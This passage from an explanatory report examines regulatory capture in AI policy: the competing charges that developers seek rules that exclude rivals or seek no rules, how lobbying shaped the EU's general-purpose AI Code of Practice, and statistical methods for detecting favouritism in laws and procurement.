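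Here the answer to all five questions is yes. Tavrin shaped a law through access that nobody else had. The law's declared purpose can serve as the account of the public interest. It was to have outsiders test powerful models before release, but some of the most powerful are now exempt. Newcomers pay for tests that Tavrin avoids, and the public bears the extra risk. The emails are good evidence that the chair would otherwise have left the exemption out. Without the safety records, the regulator will struggle to show that the exemption was a mistake. Under the definitions of 2000, all this would count as influence.

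The verdict could change if the country's own standards agency had already recommended the exemption for technical reasons. The chair might well have adopted it then without Tavrin. The clause would be just as bad, but the evidence that Tavrin caused it would be much weaker.

### The charge that incumbents want safety rules

Critics charge that the leading frontier AI developers want safety rules in order to shut out rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes a forceful version of this argument, applying Stigler's reasoning about organised industries to rules written for a particular technology. The paper argues that agencies that lack expertise turn to the industry for guidance, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Because rule-making is slow and legally risky, agencies also avoid revising old rules, which lets the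 early winners keep their advantage.

The cost of compliance can have the same effect even if nobody plans it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that high costs can entrench incumbents because only large labs can afford to comply. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a fixed threshold covering only the most advanced models today will later cover much more ordinary ones, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

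Sincere campaigners can help the incumbents. In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, Baptists support a ban on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly profit from it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

The main reply is that a burden on small firms doesn't show that large ones sought it. Safety rules for medicines also favour companies that can pay for trials, and few people would abolish the trials for that reason. A legislature can also reduce the burden by exempting small developers, and a company that can afford the computing power for a frontier model can probably afford to test it. Ball would address the threshold problem by overseeing frontier companies instead of individual models, through voluntary private certification. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the law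 of fraud and negligence. But large companies with enough power to shape new rules may also be able to prevent them.

A developer's specific requests are more informative than its general support for regulation. A company that wants to exclude rivals would likely oppose exemptions for small firms, or ask for requirements that it already meets and its rivals don't. A charge of capture fits poorly if the company supports duties that fall only on itself and its largest competitors.

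### The charge that developers want no rules

The opposite charge is that developers use their influence to keep regulation weak or prevent it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, which occurs when organised firms make regulation weaker than legislators intended or than is in the public interest. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Banks have also chosen the legal form that put them under the least demanding regulator.

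Companies should find it easier to unite behind lower compliance costs, which help all of them, than behind a barrier to entry, which helps some and hurts others. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common in the United States than pressure to expand it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that companies present AI development as a race against hostile countries, which makes leniency look like the only patriotic choice. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also worried mainly about capture that leaves AI with missing, weak or lopsided regulation. The strongest form of the charge is that such capture can be hard to see. Rivals can read a licensing law and challenge it in court, but a bill that dies in committee may leave almost no trace. People later injured by an unsafe product may never learn that a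 rule could have protected them.

In reply, a developer can point out that some bills are bad and that opposing them is part of politics. General law still applies when no special AI law exists. Voters may also have chosen a government that promised to deregulate, and Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation through elections less likely to be capture than an agency's quiet retreat from its duties. Officials may believe in the race with China for their own reasons, in which case the companies' arguments changed nothing. Companies' requests are also mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed that federal agencies develop "robust capabilities" to assess powerful AI systems. A company that wanted no oversight would be unlikely to propose this, although testing burdens a developer little if the government has no power to delay a release.

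The two charges could apply to different companies or to the same one. A developer could support licences that burden newcomers and also oppose liability for the harm its own models do. An observer alleging exclusion would need to show that the rule burdens rivals more than safety requires, while one alleging corrosive capture would need to show that the protection falls short and that developers helped to cause the shortfall. The distinction matters because repeal could remedy the harm from a rule that exists to exclude competitors, but would remove whatever protection corrosive capture had left.

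### Disagreement, agreement and bad faith

People disagree about the public interest in AI. Some would accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for faster medical research, and others would not. Carpenter and Moss ask only that anyone who alleges capture state and defend an account of the public interest. They do not settle whether to measure it by the repeated choices of democratic majorities or by an economist's estimate of costs and benefits. For an AI rule, an observer could try several accounts, such as the statute's declared purpose, the record of past votes and an estimate of costs and benefits. A charge of capture is fairly secure if it holds under all of them, but it is mostly a disagreement about policy if it holds only for someone who already thinks AI development should go faster or slower.

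Officials may also agree with a company because the company is right. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators need specialised information that only businesses have. Policy in these industries can appear to favour business even when the regulator is pursuing the public interest, and the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Frontier AI is a good example of such an industry. Adopting a developer's testing method therefore does not show that a regulator is captured. An observer still has to ask whether others could challenge the method and who would be harmed if it is poor.

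An accusation of capture can itself serve an industry. Some writers on AI policy use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for companies that call a proposed rule captured in order to defeat it. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar habit among scholars, from Stigler onwards, of finding capture and moving straight to calling for deregulation. They criticise a 2002 study by the economist Simeon Djankov and co-authors, on the rules for starting a business, for allowing only two possibilities, good regulation in the public interest and bad captured regulation. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that encouraged governments around the world to relax such rules.

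Moss and Carpenter answer this with a calculation. Let B be a rule's benefits to the public, K its ordinary costs and C the loss that capture adds. If the test is only whether the rule does more good than harm, capture is weak when B − K − C is positive and strong when it is negative. Suppose a testing law has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and a clause favouring incumbents causes a further loss of 25. The law is still worth 35, so repealing it would lose that value, while removing the clause would gain 25. If the clause caused a loss of 70 instead, the law would be worth 100 − 40 − 70, or −10, and the public would be better off without it unless the legislature could repair it.

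Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI rules, but the calculation shows that whether a rule is captured and whether it should be repealed are separate questions. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. A company that would profit from repeal may still be right about the capture, since rivals are often the first to notice a clause written against them. To justify repeal, it would also have to show that the rule is worse than no rule and that no amendment would fix it.

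## Tracing who shaped the text of a rule

A rule usually goes through several drafts, and people who want it changed often put their requests in writing. Comparing the drafts with these requests can show who asked for a clause, who objected, and whether officials had another reason to adopt it. This comparison is often the best evidence on two of the five questions in the test for lawful capture: whether a firm's influence reached the rule, and whether the decision would have been different without it.

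### Building the record

The work has four steps:

1. Collect the documents and date them. The record should include every draft, the law that the rule carries out, consultation responses, registers of officials' meetings, and any correspondence that freedom-of-information requests can obtain. One applicant used AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, to ask who had taken part in each drafting round of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

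2. Mark each change between drafts and note its effect. Replacing "shall" with "are encouraged to" turns a duty into a suggestion, while a reworded heading may change nothing.

3. Match each change to the requests that came before it. The list should cover requests from all sides, including those that officials refused.

4. Record who asked, who opposed and what reasons officials gave. If officials had already proposed the same change in an earlier paper, a company's later request explains little.

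Refused requests matter because a list of successes alone is misleading. Suppose Tavrin, the invented developer, makes 40 requests and wins 10, while a consumer group makes 8 and wins 2. Both succeeded a quarter of the time, though a list of Tavrin's ten wins would look damning. Counting wins and refusals isn't enough either, since one exemption may be worth more to Tavrin than nine corrected definitions.

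### Comparing wording by computer

Software can search thousands of comments for wording that reappears in a rule. A simple method lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each text and counts the runs that two texts share. A new clause of 24 words contains 20 such runs (24 − 5 + 1). If 15 of them also appear in Tavrin's submission, the overlap is 75%. The observer should first remove any runs that were in the previous draft or the parent law, because everyone quotes those. The observer should then check whether other submissions match the clause equally well.

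A high overlap suggests a common origin, but Tavrin and the officials may both have copied an international standard. Commenters also copy from each other or from a template. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) shows two comments on AI and copyright, one from an artist and one from a small-business owner, that are nearly identical apart from the personal details. Officials may also adopt a company's sentence because it is clearer than their own. A low overlap does not prove independence, since officials can grant a request in their own words.

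### Business influence on US agency rules

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, which gives researchers unusually good records. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. The influence of business grew with its share of the comments.

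Later work extends this to less public stages. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Haeder and Yackee compared changes in rules with records of lobbying meetings at the White House office that reviews the rules. They found that more lobbying went with more extensive changes, and that the process tended to favour business.

Tran and colleagues instead studied what evidence commenters give officials about AI. Their November 2026 study tests for "information capture", in which firms gain control over a regulator through the volume and complexity of the technical information they supply. From a search of federal dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information), they kept 40, from ten agencies, that strongly concerned AI and had led to a government response. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments under two pages, mass-campaign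 letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

A language model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers checked it against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and dockets. A comment of typical length had about four citations if it came from a business, nearly seven if it came from a trade association, and more than nine if it came from a civil society group or university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

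Businesses also resembled other commenters in citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

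Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. This finding usefully corrects the assumption that companies overwhelm regulators with studies. But a developer can assert what it knows about its own models without citing anything, so a count of citations misses that knowledge. Businesses may also leave it to their trade associations to cite legal and official sources, which the associations did much more often.

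The result doesn't contradict Yackee and Yackee, who studied effects on final rules. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure those effects because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. Businesses could cite less and still have more influence on final rules. An agency's mention of a comment isn't a good measure of success. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

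### How the EU came to write a code for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral, which France's former digital minister Cédric O had joined, also opposed regulating the models themselves. Parliament, the member states and the Commission settled the matter in December after about 36 hours of talks.

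The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, says the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. That is a fair description if the baseline is Parliament's text, but developers ended up with more duties than the Commission proposed in 2021. Anyone who says a rule became weaker therefore has to name the draft they are comparing it with.

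The Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A company that refuses to sign it must still meet its duties under the Act.

### Who had access to the drafters

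Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code for the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. The AI Office chose them partly for their lack of financial interests, according to their own *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025). The experts received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, so the consultation was broad.

The companies could also meet the experts who chaired the working groups at separate workshops for model providers. US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, about 350 other organisations could join only the larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Its sources said the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got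 their own workshop only after the third draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but official documents confirm its main point. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions the provider workshops and a plan to hold more workshops for civil society and downstream industry. It describes the draft as written by independent experts and reflecting the views of around 1,000 stakeholders. Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Separate workshops also had a practical rationale, since the providers would have to carry out the measures.

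Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) later made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that, near the end of the process, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and showed the latest text only to them. If so, other participants could not answer requests about wording they had not seen.

Two of the consultants that supported the AI Office had ties to large technology companies. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant to French companies, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said such ties don't automatically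 amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants' influence over the text depends on what work they did. Booking rooms gives them little, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

### Matching requests to changes in the Code

Companies also took their requests to member states, whose representatives sit on the board that assesses the Code. Germany publishes many of these requests in its Lobbyregister. In the register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), Google lists six papers on the Code, one of them 102 pages long. Google sent its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. According to the Lobbyregister, Microsoft had sent its *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* to the economics ministry a week earlier. Both companies sent their papers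 after the second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and before the third came out on 11 March 2025, so the papers could have influenced the changes between the two drafts.

| Subject | Second draft | Company request | Third draft | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of risks | Google and Microsoft: make it optional | Discrimination on the list for "potential consideration" | Other laws, and other parts of the Act, deal with such risks better |
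| Training data from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | Google: require only "reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether web crawlers obeyed opt-outs | The copyright section is simpler and clearer |
| Safety frameworks and model reports | Publish, with redactions | Google: limit public disclosure | Publish only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Closer fit with the Act |
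| Performance indicators | Included | Google: don't prescribe how to meet the objectives | Removed | Sharper reporting duties replace them |
| Outside assessment of models | Required | Google and Microsoft: more flexibility or internal testing | Still required | None needed |

The table covers only requests that are easy to match, so it can't provide a success rate. It does show that the companies got several important changes they asked for and failed to get at least one.

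Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for the change on discrimination in identical words. It infers that the two competitors coordinated, but they may instead have copied a trade association's draft. Either way, the shared wording is evidence about the relationship between the companies and doesn't show that the rule's drafters followed them.

Other groups had asked for the opposite. CAIDP, an American research and advocacy group, wanted "violations of fundamental rights at scale" on the list of systemic risks. After the third draft, several of the Act's negotiators protested to the commissioner responsible that voluntary treatment of such risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" of December 2023 (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Marietje Schaake told Fortune (2025) that she and the other drafters looked forward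 to engaging with all stakeholders on the final version.

Both sides can cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It mentions harm to fundamental rights, which supports the negotiators. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which supports the drafters, because weaker models discriminate too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, responds in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, and that existing laws leave gaps. The drafters' explanation is therefore disputable but not an obvious pretext.

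On copyright, the third draft adopted Google's proposed phrase, "reasonable efforts". Lawyers use that phrase constantly, so the match in substance is better evidence than the match in wording. Google and Microsoft both objected that reports every six months would take staff away from more useful work, but their short papers share almost no wording on the point. A computer comparison would probably have missed that they made the same argument.

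Secondary accounts need checking against the drafts. The third draft contains both a ban on copyright-infringing uses, with an exception for open-source models, and a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output, but Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the duty replaced the ban. The group also dates the division between mandatory and other risks to the second draft, while Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* traces it to the first.

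Some changes can't be traced to any known request. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* notes that many of the copyright concessions for small firms disappeared between the second and third drafts. Their removal could help large developers, but that doesn't show that large developers asked for it.

The drafters may have softened the text for other reasons. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that even the third draft went beyond the Act, which was also the companies' main complaint. The Commission had by then made competitiveness a priority, and the US government opposed European AI rules. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised at a summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden", so political pressure could have affected the third draft. News of a US government letter against the Code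 came only in late April, so the letter is a more plausible influence on the final version than on the third draft.

There is good evidence that developers had better access and that the drafters made changes the developers wanted. It doesn't show whether the drafters would have made the same changes anyway. Minutes of the provider workshops and the drafters' notes on each change would help most to settle that question.

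### The final Code and the simplification proposals

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Google signed but complained that the Code departed from EU copyright law, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, welcomed better protection of trade secrets, but another trade group, CCIA, said the copyright section had got worse.

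At least one late request failed. An unsigned industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to remove "harmful manipulation" from the mandatory list, but the final Code kept it there, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The paper is probably Microsoft's, since its number in the German register matches the date Microsoft updated its entry.

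The Commission then proposed changing the Act itself. On 19 November 2025 it presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and took comments until 11 March 2026, according to the Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026). The package would postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards for them were late. It would also drop a duty to register certain systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk.

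The US government had already urged the EU to pause the Act in a letter of April 2025. But late standards would be a reason for delay even if nobody had lobbied. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomes that Parliament and the member states both restored the registration duty in their negotiating positions, but objects that providers would no longer have to enter their reason for claiming the exemption. The Commission, Parliament and the member states had not agreed on a final text when Amnesty wrote. To trace who shaped the package, an observer would compare the Commission's proposal, the two negotiating positions and the adopted law.

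The duties for general-purpose models took effect before this package, on 2 August 2025. The Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine providers to begin a year later. Signing the Code remains voluntary.

### What draft comparison misses

If a developer persuades a ministry not to start work on a liability law, there is no text to compare. The EU's AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI, left a written record only because the Commission proposed it before abandoning it. For rules that nobody proposed, an observer can look at old work programmes, unused impact assessments and the laws of similar countries. These sources can show that a rule was possible, but they seldom show who stopped it.

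Oral requests leave little more than a diary entry. A register can record that Google met a commissioner about the Code without recording what Google asked for, so registers may miss much of what firms request. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

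Officials may also give companies what they want before anyone asks. The Code's drafters knew that it would achieve little if the main developers refused to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the aim was to give companies "enough to get them to sign". A drafter who softened a measure for that reason might have received no request and might sincerely describe the change as realism, so interviews are only a partial remedy. An internal draft from before the drafters began to worry about signatures would be better evidence, if one exists and the Commission releases it.

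## Testing whether public decisions favour a few firms

A company that makes its requests in private may leave no text to compare with a rule. But governments usually record who received a contract, a tax break or a permit, and researchers have looked for capture in patterns in those decisions. Unlike surveys of managers, this method doesn't depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

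A pattern of public decisions favouring a few firms mainly helps show whether identifiable firms gain while others lose, which is one question in the test for lawful capture. It seldom shows how the firms obtained their gains. Contracts are harder to judge because a single contract isn't a rule. Favouritism in contracts is capture only when it is so regular that a public body has in effect stopped working for the public.

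### Counting favours and measuring their concentration

Preferential treatment is a tax break, exemption, subsidy, licence or contract term that a government grants to named or identifiable firms. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005), in *Laws for Sale*, searched for it in the laws and regulations of Russia's regions from 1992 to 2000. Nieves Zúñiga (2021), in *State Capture: Rethinking its Characteristics, Manifestations and Enablers*, draws partly on their work to list such favours, which include investment credits, official delays in tax payments, free grants of state property, and special economic status for the territory where a firm operates.

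Slinko and colleagues measured a firm's political power by the number of favours it received. To measure capture of a whole region, they looked at how concentrated the favours were among the five firms that received the most. A region that gives tax breaks to many firms may simply have a generous industrial policy, but that explanation is less convincing if one firm gets most of the tax breaks.

A common way to score concentration is to square each firm's share of the total and add up the squares. Suppose a region grants twenty favours to five firms, which receive 12, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their shares are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so the score is 0.405. If each firm had received four favours, the score would be 0.2, the lowest possible with five firms. If one firm had received all twenty, it would be 1.

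Politically powerful firms performed better on average. Where capture was high, politically connected firms did better, unconnected firms did worse, small businesses grew less, and the state was less able to raise tax. These results resemble what the surveys found in high-capture countries, although Slinko and colleagues used legal texts instead of managers' opinions.

Counting favours gives a free factory the same weight as a month's delay in paying tax, and it misses any favour that officials kept out of the published law. A large firm may also receive more favours because it employs more people. If the firm with 12 of the 20 favours also produced 60% of the region's output, the score of 0.405 would be much less suspicious.

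### Finding suspicious contracts

Public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies, leaves far more records than regional lawmaking. In *From corruption to state capture*, Fazekas and Tóth (2014) collected the official announcements of 53,244 Hungarian contracts from 2009 to 2012, worth about €11.6 billion. They began with more than 30 possible signs of a rigged tender and kept those that predicted both a single bid and repeated awards to the same company, after adjusting for other explanations such as the product and the number of competitors.

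One such red flag is a very short deadline. Where companies had five days or fewer to bid, including a weekend, a single bid was 21.2% more likely than where they had over 20 days. Other red flags include eligibility criteria so long that only one company may meet them, and a contract that changes after the award. Fazekas and Tóth combined the flags into an index from 0 (lowest risk) to 1 (highest). Each flag adds at most 0.096, so a tender with three flags at full weight and no others would score about 0.29.

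Many risky contracts don't necessarily mean capture. Suppose four ministries sign ten contracts each, and ten of the forty look rigged. If each ministry has two or three of them, oversight is probably weak everywhere. If all ten are at one ministry and go to the same few suppliers, that ministry may have been captured. Fazekas and Tóth therefore grouped public bodies and suppliers by the average risk of their contracts and by how much that risk varied from one contract to another:

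| Group | Average risk, 2009–10 | Relative variation, 2009–10 | Share of organisations, 2009–10 | Share of organisations, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.268 | 0.103 | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Occasionally corrupt | 0.242 | 0.517 | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Partly captured | 0.304 | 0.304 | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| Fully captured | 0.549 | 0.140 | 19.6% | 19.8% |

They concluded that about 60% of organisations were partly or fully captured, but the evidence for that figure is weak. The "partly captured" group had an average risk of 0.304 in 2009–10, which was below the average of 0.332 for all organisations and only slightly above that of the "clean" group. Only the fully captured fifth differs clearly from the rest. The 60% also covers both public bodies and private suppliers, although the paper's later version applies it to public bodies alone.

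In that later version, Fazekas and Tóth also looked for communities of organisations that traded mainly with each other. In 2009–10, 32% of organisations belonged to a community in which more than two-thirds of the members were partly or fully captured. The link between an organisation's community and its capture status was statistically significant but weak, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the government changed in 2010, organisations at the centre of the network became relatively riskier, though still less risky than those at the edge. Fazekas and Tóth don't attribute this to the new leaders' political style alone, because the government was also centralising public administration.

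The index measures a lack of competition, so outside checks are needed to show whether it also indicates corruption. The differences found in those checks were all in the expected direction, but most were small. Contracts of firms with direct political connections scored only 0.011 higher than those of other firms, and contracts of firms registered in tax havens scored 0.020 higher. A high score is a reason to investigate a buyer, but it is far from proof that anyone rigged a tender.

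Hungarian organisations still use this approach. *Tender Champions 2022* (2023), by the Hungarian branch of the campaign group Transparency International, covers about 34,000 contracts that 2,500 companies won between 2019 and 2021. It flags companies that won the most valuable contracts, owners who held public positions, and winners whose ownership was concentrated in a few people. *Statistical Flash Report 2026:1* (2026), by the Budapest research centre CRCB, compares individual buyers with the national average. Since 2015, the state railways' contracts have scored 0.15 to 0.29 points above that average on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the gap has lasted a decade, it is harder to attribute to a few unusual purchases.

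None of this shows what officials received in return. In *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing*, Mironov and Zhuravskaya (2013) looked for these payments in Russia by studying money that large firms secretly moved out of their accounts, and found that firms with public contracts secretly funded regional elections. Where firms can fund campaigns openly, an observer could compare the dates of contracts and donations without finding secret transfers.

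### Comparing connected firms with their rivals

Researchers usually struggle to identify which firms have close ties to a ruler. They could do so in Tunisia because, after the 2011 revolution, the new government confiscated the businesses of former president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali and his relatives. In *All in the Family*, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2014) matched 220 of these firms to the national business register and to tax records. A revised version listed 662 firms, though only 252 of them had reported both output and employees in any year.

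They compared these firms with their rivals in two kinds of industry. In heavily regulated industries, a firm needed government permission to operate, and foreign investors also faced restrictions. Telecommunications and air transport were among them. The revised version gives the family's share of each kind:

| Family firms' share of | Heavily regulated industries | Other industries under the investment code |
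|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Jobs | 10.5% | 1% |
| Output | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Net profits | 54.5% | 3.3% |

The comparison between industries matters because the family's firms may have done well through business ability alone. That ability should have put them ahead of their rivals in every industry, so it doesn't explain why their advantage was so much greater where the state controlled entry, unless the family had skills useful only in those industries. Rijkers and colleagues mention one such skill, an ability to navigate the Tunisian bureaucracy, and accept that they can't prove abuse of the rules.

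A few very large firms account for most of the result. Many of the family's firms were tiny, and only 89 made a profit. When Rijkers and colleagues gave every firm equal weight, the family's advantage in market share was no greater in heavily regulated industries than in others. When they weighted firms by turnover, it was 57.6 percentage points greater. The family's share of private-sector profits also depends on the measure used, falling from 16% of net profits to 11% when loss-making firms are excluded.

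Officials could use an entry rule to remove a firm's competitor. Ben Ali's wife, Leila, had founded the International School of Carthage. The education minister ordered a respected private school, which people saw as the International School's direct competitor, to close for breaking registration rules, and the order went ahead despite public protests. Rijkers and colleagues offer this as an anecdote, and it would count as capture only if officials regularly used the rules this way.

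The first version of the study also tested whether the family had changed the rules. Ben Ali signed the decrees that amended the investment code, so it was clear who had made the decisions. New restrictions were more likely in industries where his family already had firms, and they tended to coincide with the start of new family firms. The World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014), a summary for the public, treated this as proven. It counted 25 decrees, which imposed new permission requirements in 45 sectors and new limits on foreign investment in 28.

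The revised version leaves this result out of its main findings. It reports instead that as family firms gained market share in heavily regulated industries, more firms left those industries and concentration rose. There is therefore strong evidence that the family profited from protected markets, but weaker evidence that it created the protection. Relatives may also have entered industries they expected the government to protect for other reasons.

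### Estimating what connections are worth

Profits can be a poor measure of the value of political ties, because a well-connected firm may spend much of what it gains on keeping its connections. Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* used share prices instead. In the mid-1990s, repeated rumours of Indonesian President Suharto's ill health unsettled the Jakarta stock exchange. If a firm's value depended on his favour, its shares should have fallen more than those of other firms.

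Fisman identified six such episodes between 1995 and 1997 and studied 79 companies from the country's largest business groups. A consulting firm in Jakarta had already rated each group's dependence on political connections from 1 to 5. Companies belonging to Suharto's children and longtime allies scored 5. In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. In July 1996, for example, companies lost almost one percentage point more for each step up the scale.

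The gap was larger when the whole market fell further. In Fisman's estimate, each step on the scale added a loss of 0.19 percentage points, plus 0.28 points for every 1% fall in the market. Investment bankers most often told him that Suharto's sudden death would cut the market by 20%. With a fall that large, each step would add a loss of 0.19 + (0.28 × 20), or about 5.8 points. The most dependent companies, four steps from the least dependent, would therefore lose about 23 points more.

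This figure extrapolates far beyond the rumours Fisman observed and relies on the bankers' guess. The finding that connected firms lost more is better supported. Fisman checked whether their shares simply reacted more to any bad news. These shares did no worse than others in the week after Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997, or after days when the American market fell by more than 2%.

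Indonesia was unusually well suited to this test because power was so centralised. Fisman mentions an American study which found that shares of companies with ties to Senator Henry Jackson fell only slightly after his unexpected death. One senator was a small part of any company's political connections. Share prices also reflect what investors believe about favours, and they can't be used to identify which decisions produced those favours.

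### Counting decisions that favour AI developers

An observer could apply these methods to AI by recording each decision that gives a frontier developer something its competitors don't get. The record should include refusals, as with requests to change a rule.

| Decision | What to record | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Contract without open competition | Buyer, winner, money spent and the reason for limiting competition | Similar purchases of other new software |
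| Exemption from a rule | Exact wording and the number of firms that qualify | Developers of similar models that don't qualify |
| Permit for a data centre or its power supply | Waiting time and conditions | Other large industrial applicants to the same authority |
| Export licence | Approval or refusal, waiting time and conditions | Applicants to export similar products to the same country |
| Subsidy or tax break | Value and eligibility rules | Eligible firms that applied and got nothing |
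| Public equity stake | Price, size and later decisions affecting the company | Competitors in which the state owns no shares |

Each kind of decision needs its own concentration score, because a total that combined export licences with software contracts would be meaningless. Where reliable values exist, the observer should calculate the score by the value of the decisions as well as their number. Data-centre permits need particular care, since the applicant may be a cloud company or a property firm acting for a developer. Corporate links can also distort the comparison, for instance if a developer's main investor receives a subsidy.

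A government that owns part of a company may favour it even if nobody lobbies. If the government holds shares in Tavrin, the invented developer, it gains when the share price rises and loses when a regulator fines the company. The observer should therefore compare decisions about Tavrin from before and after the government bought the shares. The shares may have been a fair return for public money, so owning them isn't evidence of capture.

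Chance affects the concentration score more in AI than it did in Hungary because there are far fewer decisions. If officials award n contracts at random among k equally good firms, the average score is 1/k + (1 − 1/k)/n. With twenty contracts and five firms, the average is 0.2 + 0.8/20, or 0.24, so a score of 0.405 would stand out. With only four contracts, the average is 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 0.4, so the same score is about what random awards would produce.

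### Government AI contracts

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department announced AI agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The concentration score based on those ceilings is 0.25, the lowest possible with four winners. But the department may spend less than the ceilings. It committed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, when it announced OpenAI's agreement. If it eventually spent $70 million with one developer and $15 million, $10 million and $5 million with the others, the score based on spending would be 0.525.

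OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction", a legal form that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the department often uses for prototypes. A Hungarian-style index would probably flag it for that reason. But the form exists partly to attract companies that don't normally sell to the military, so the flag would be weak evidence of favouritism unless the department used the form far more readily for some developers than for others.

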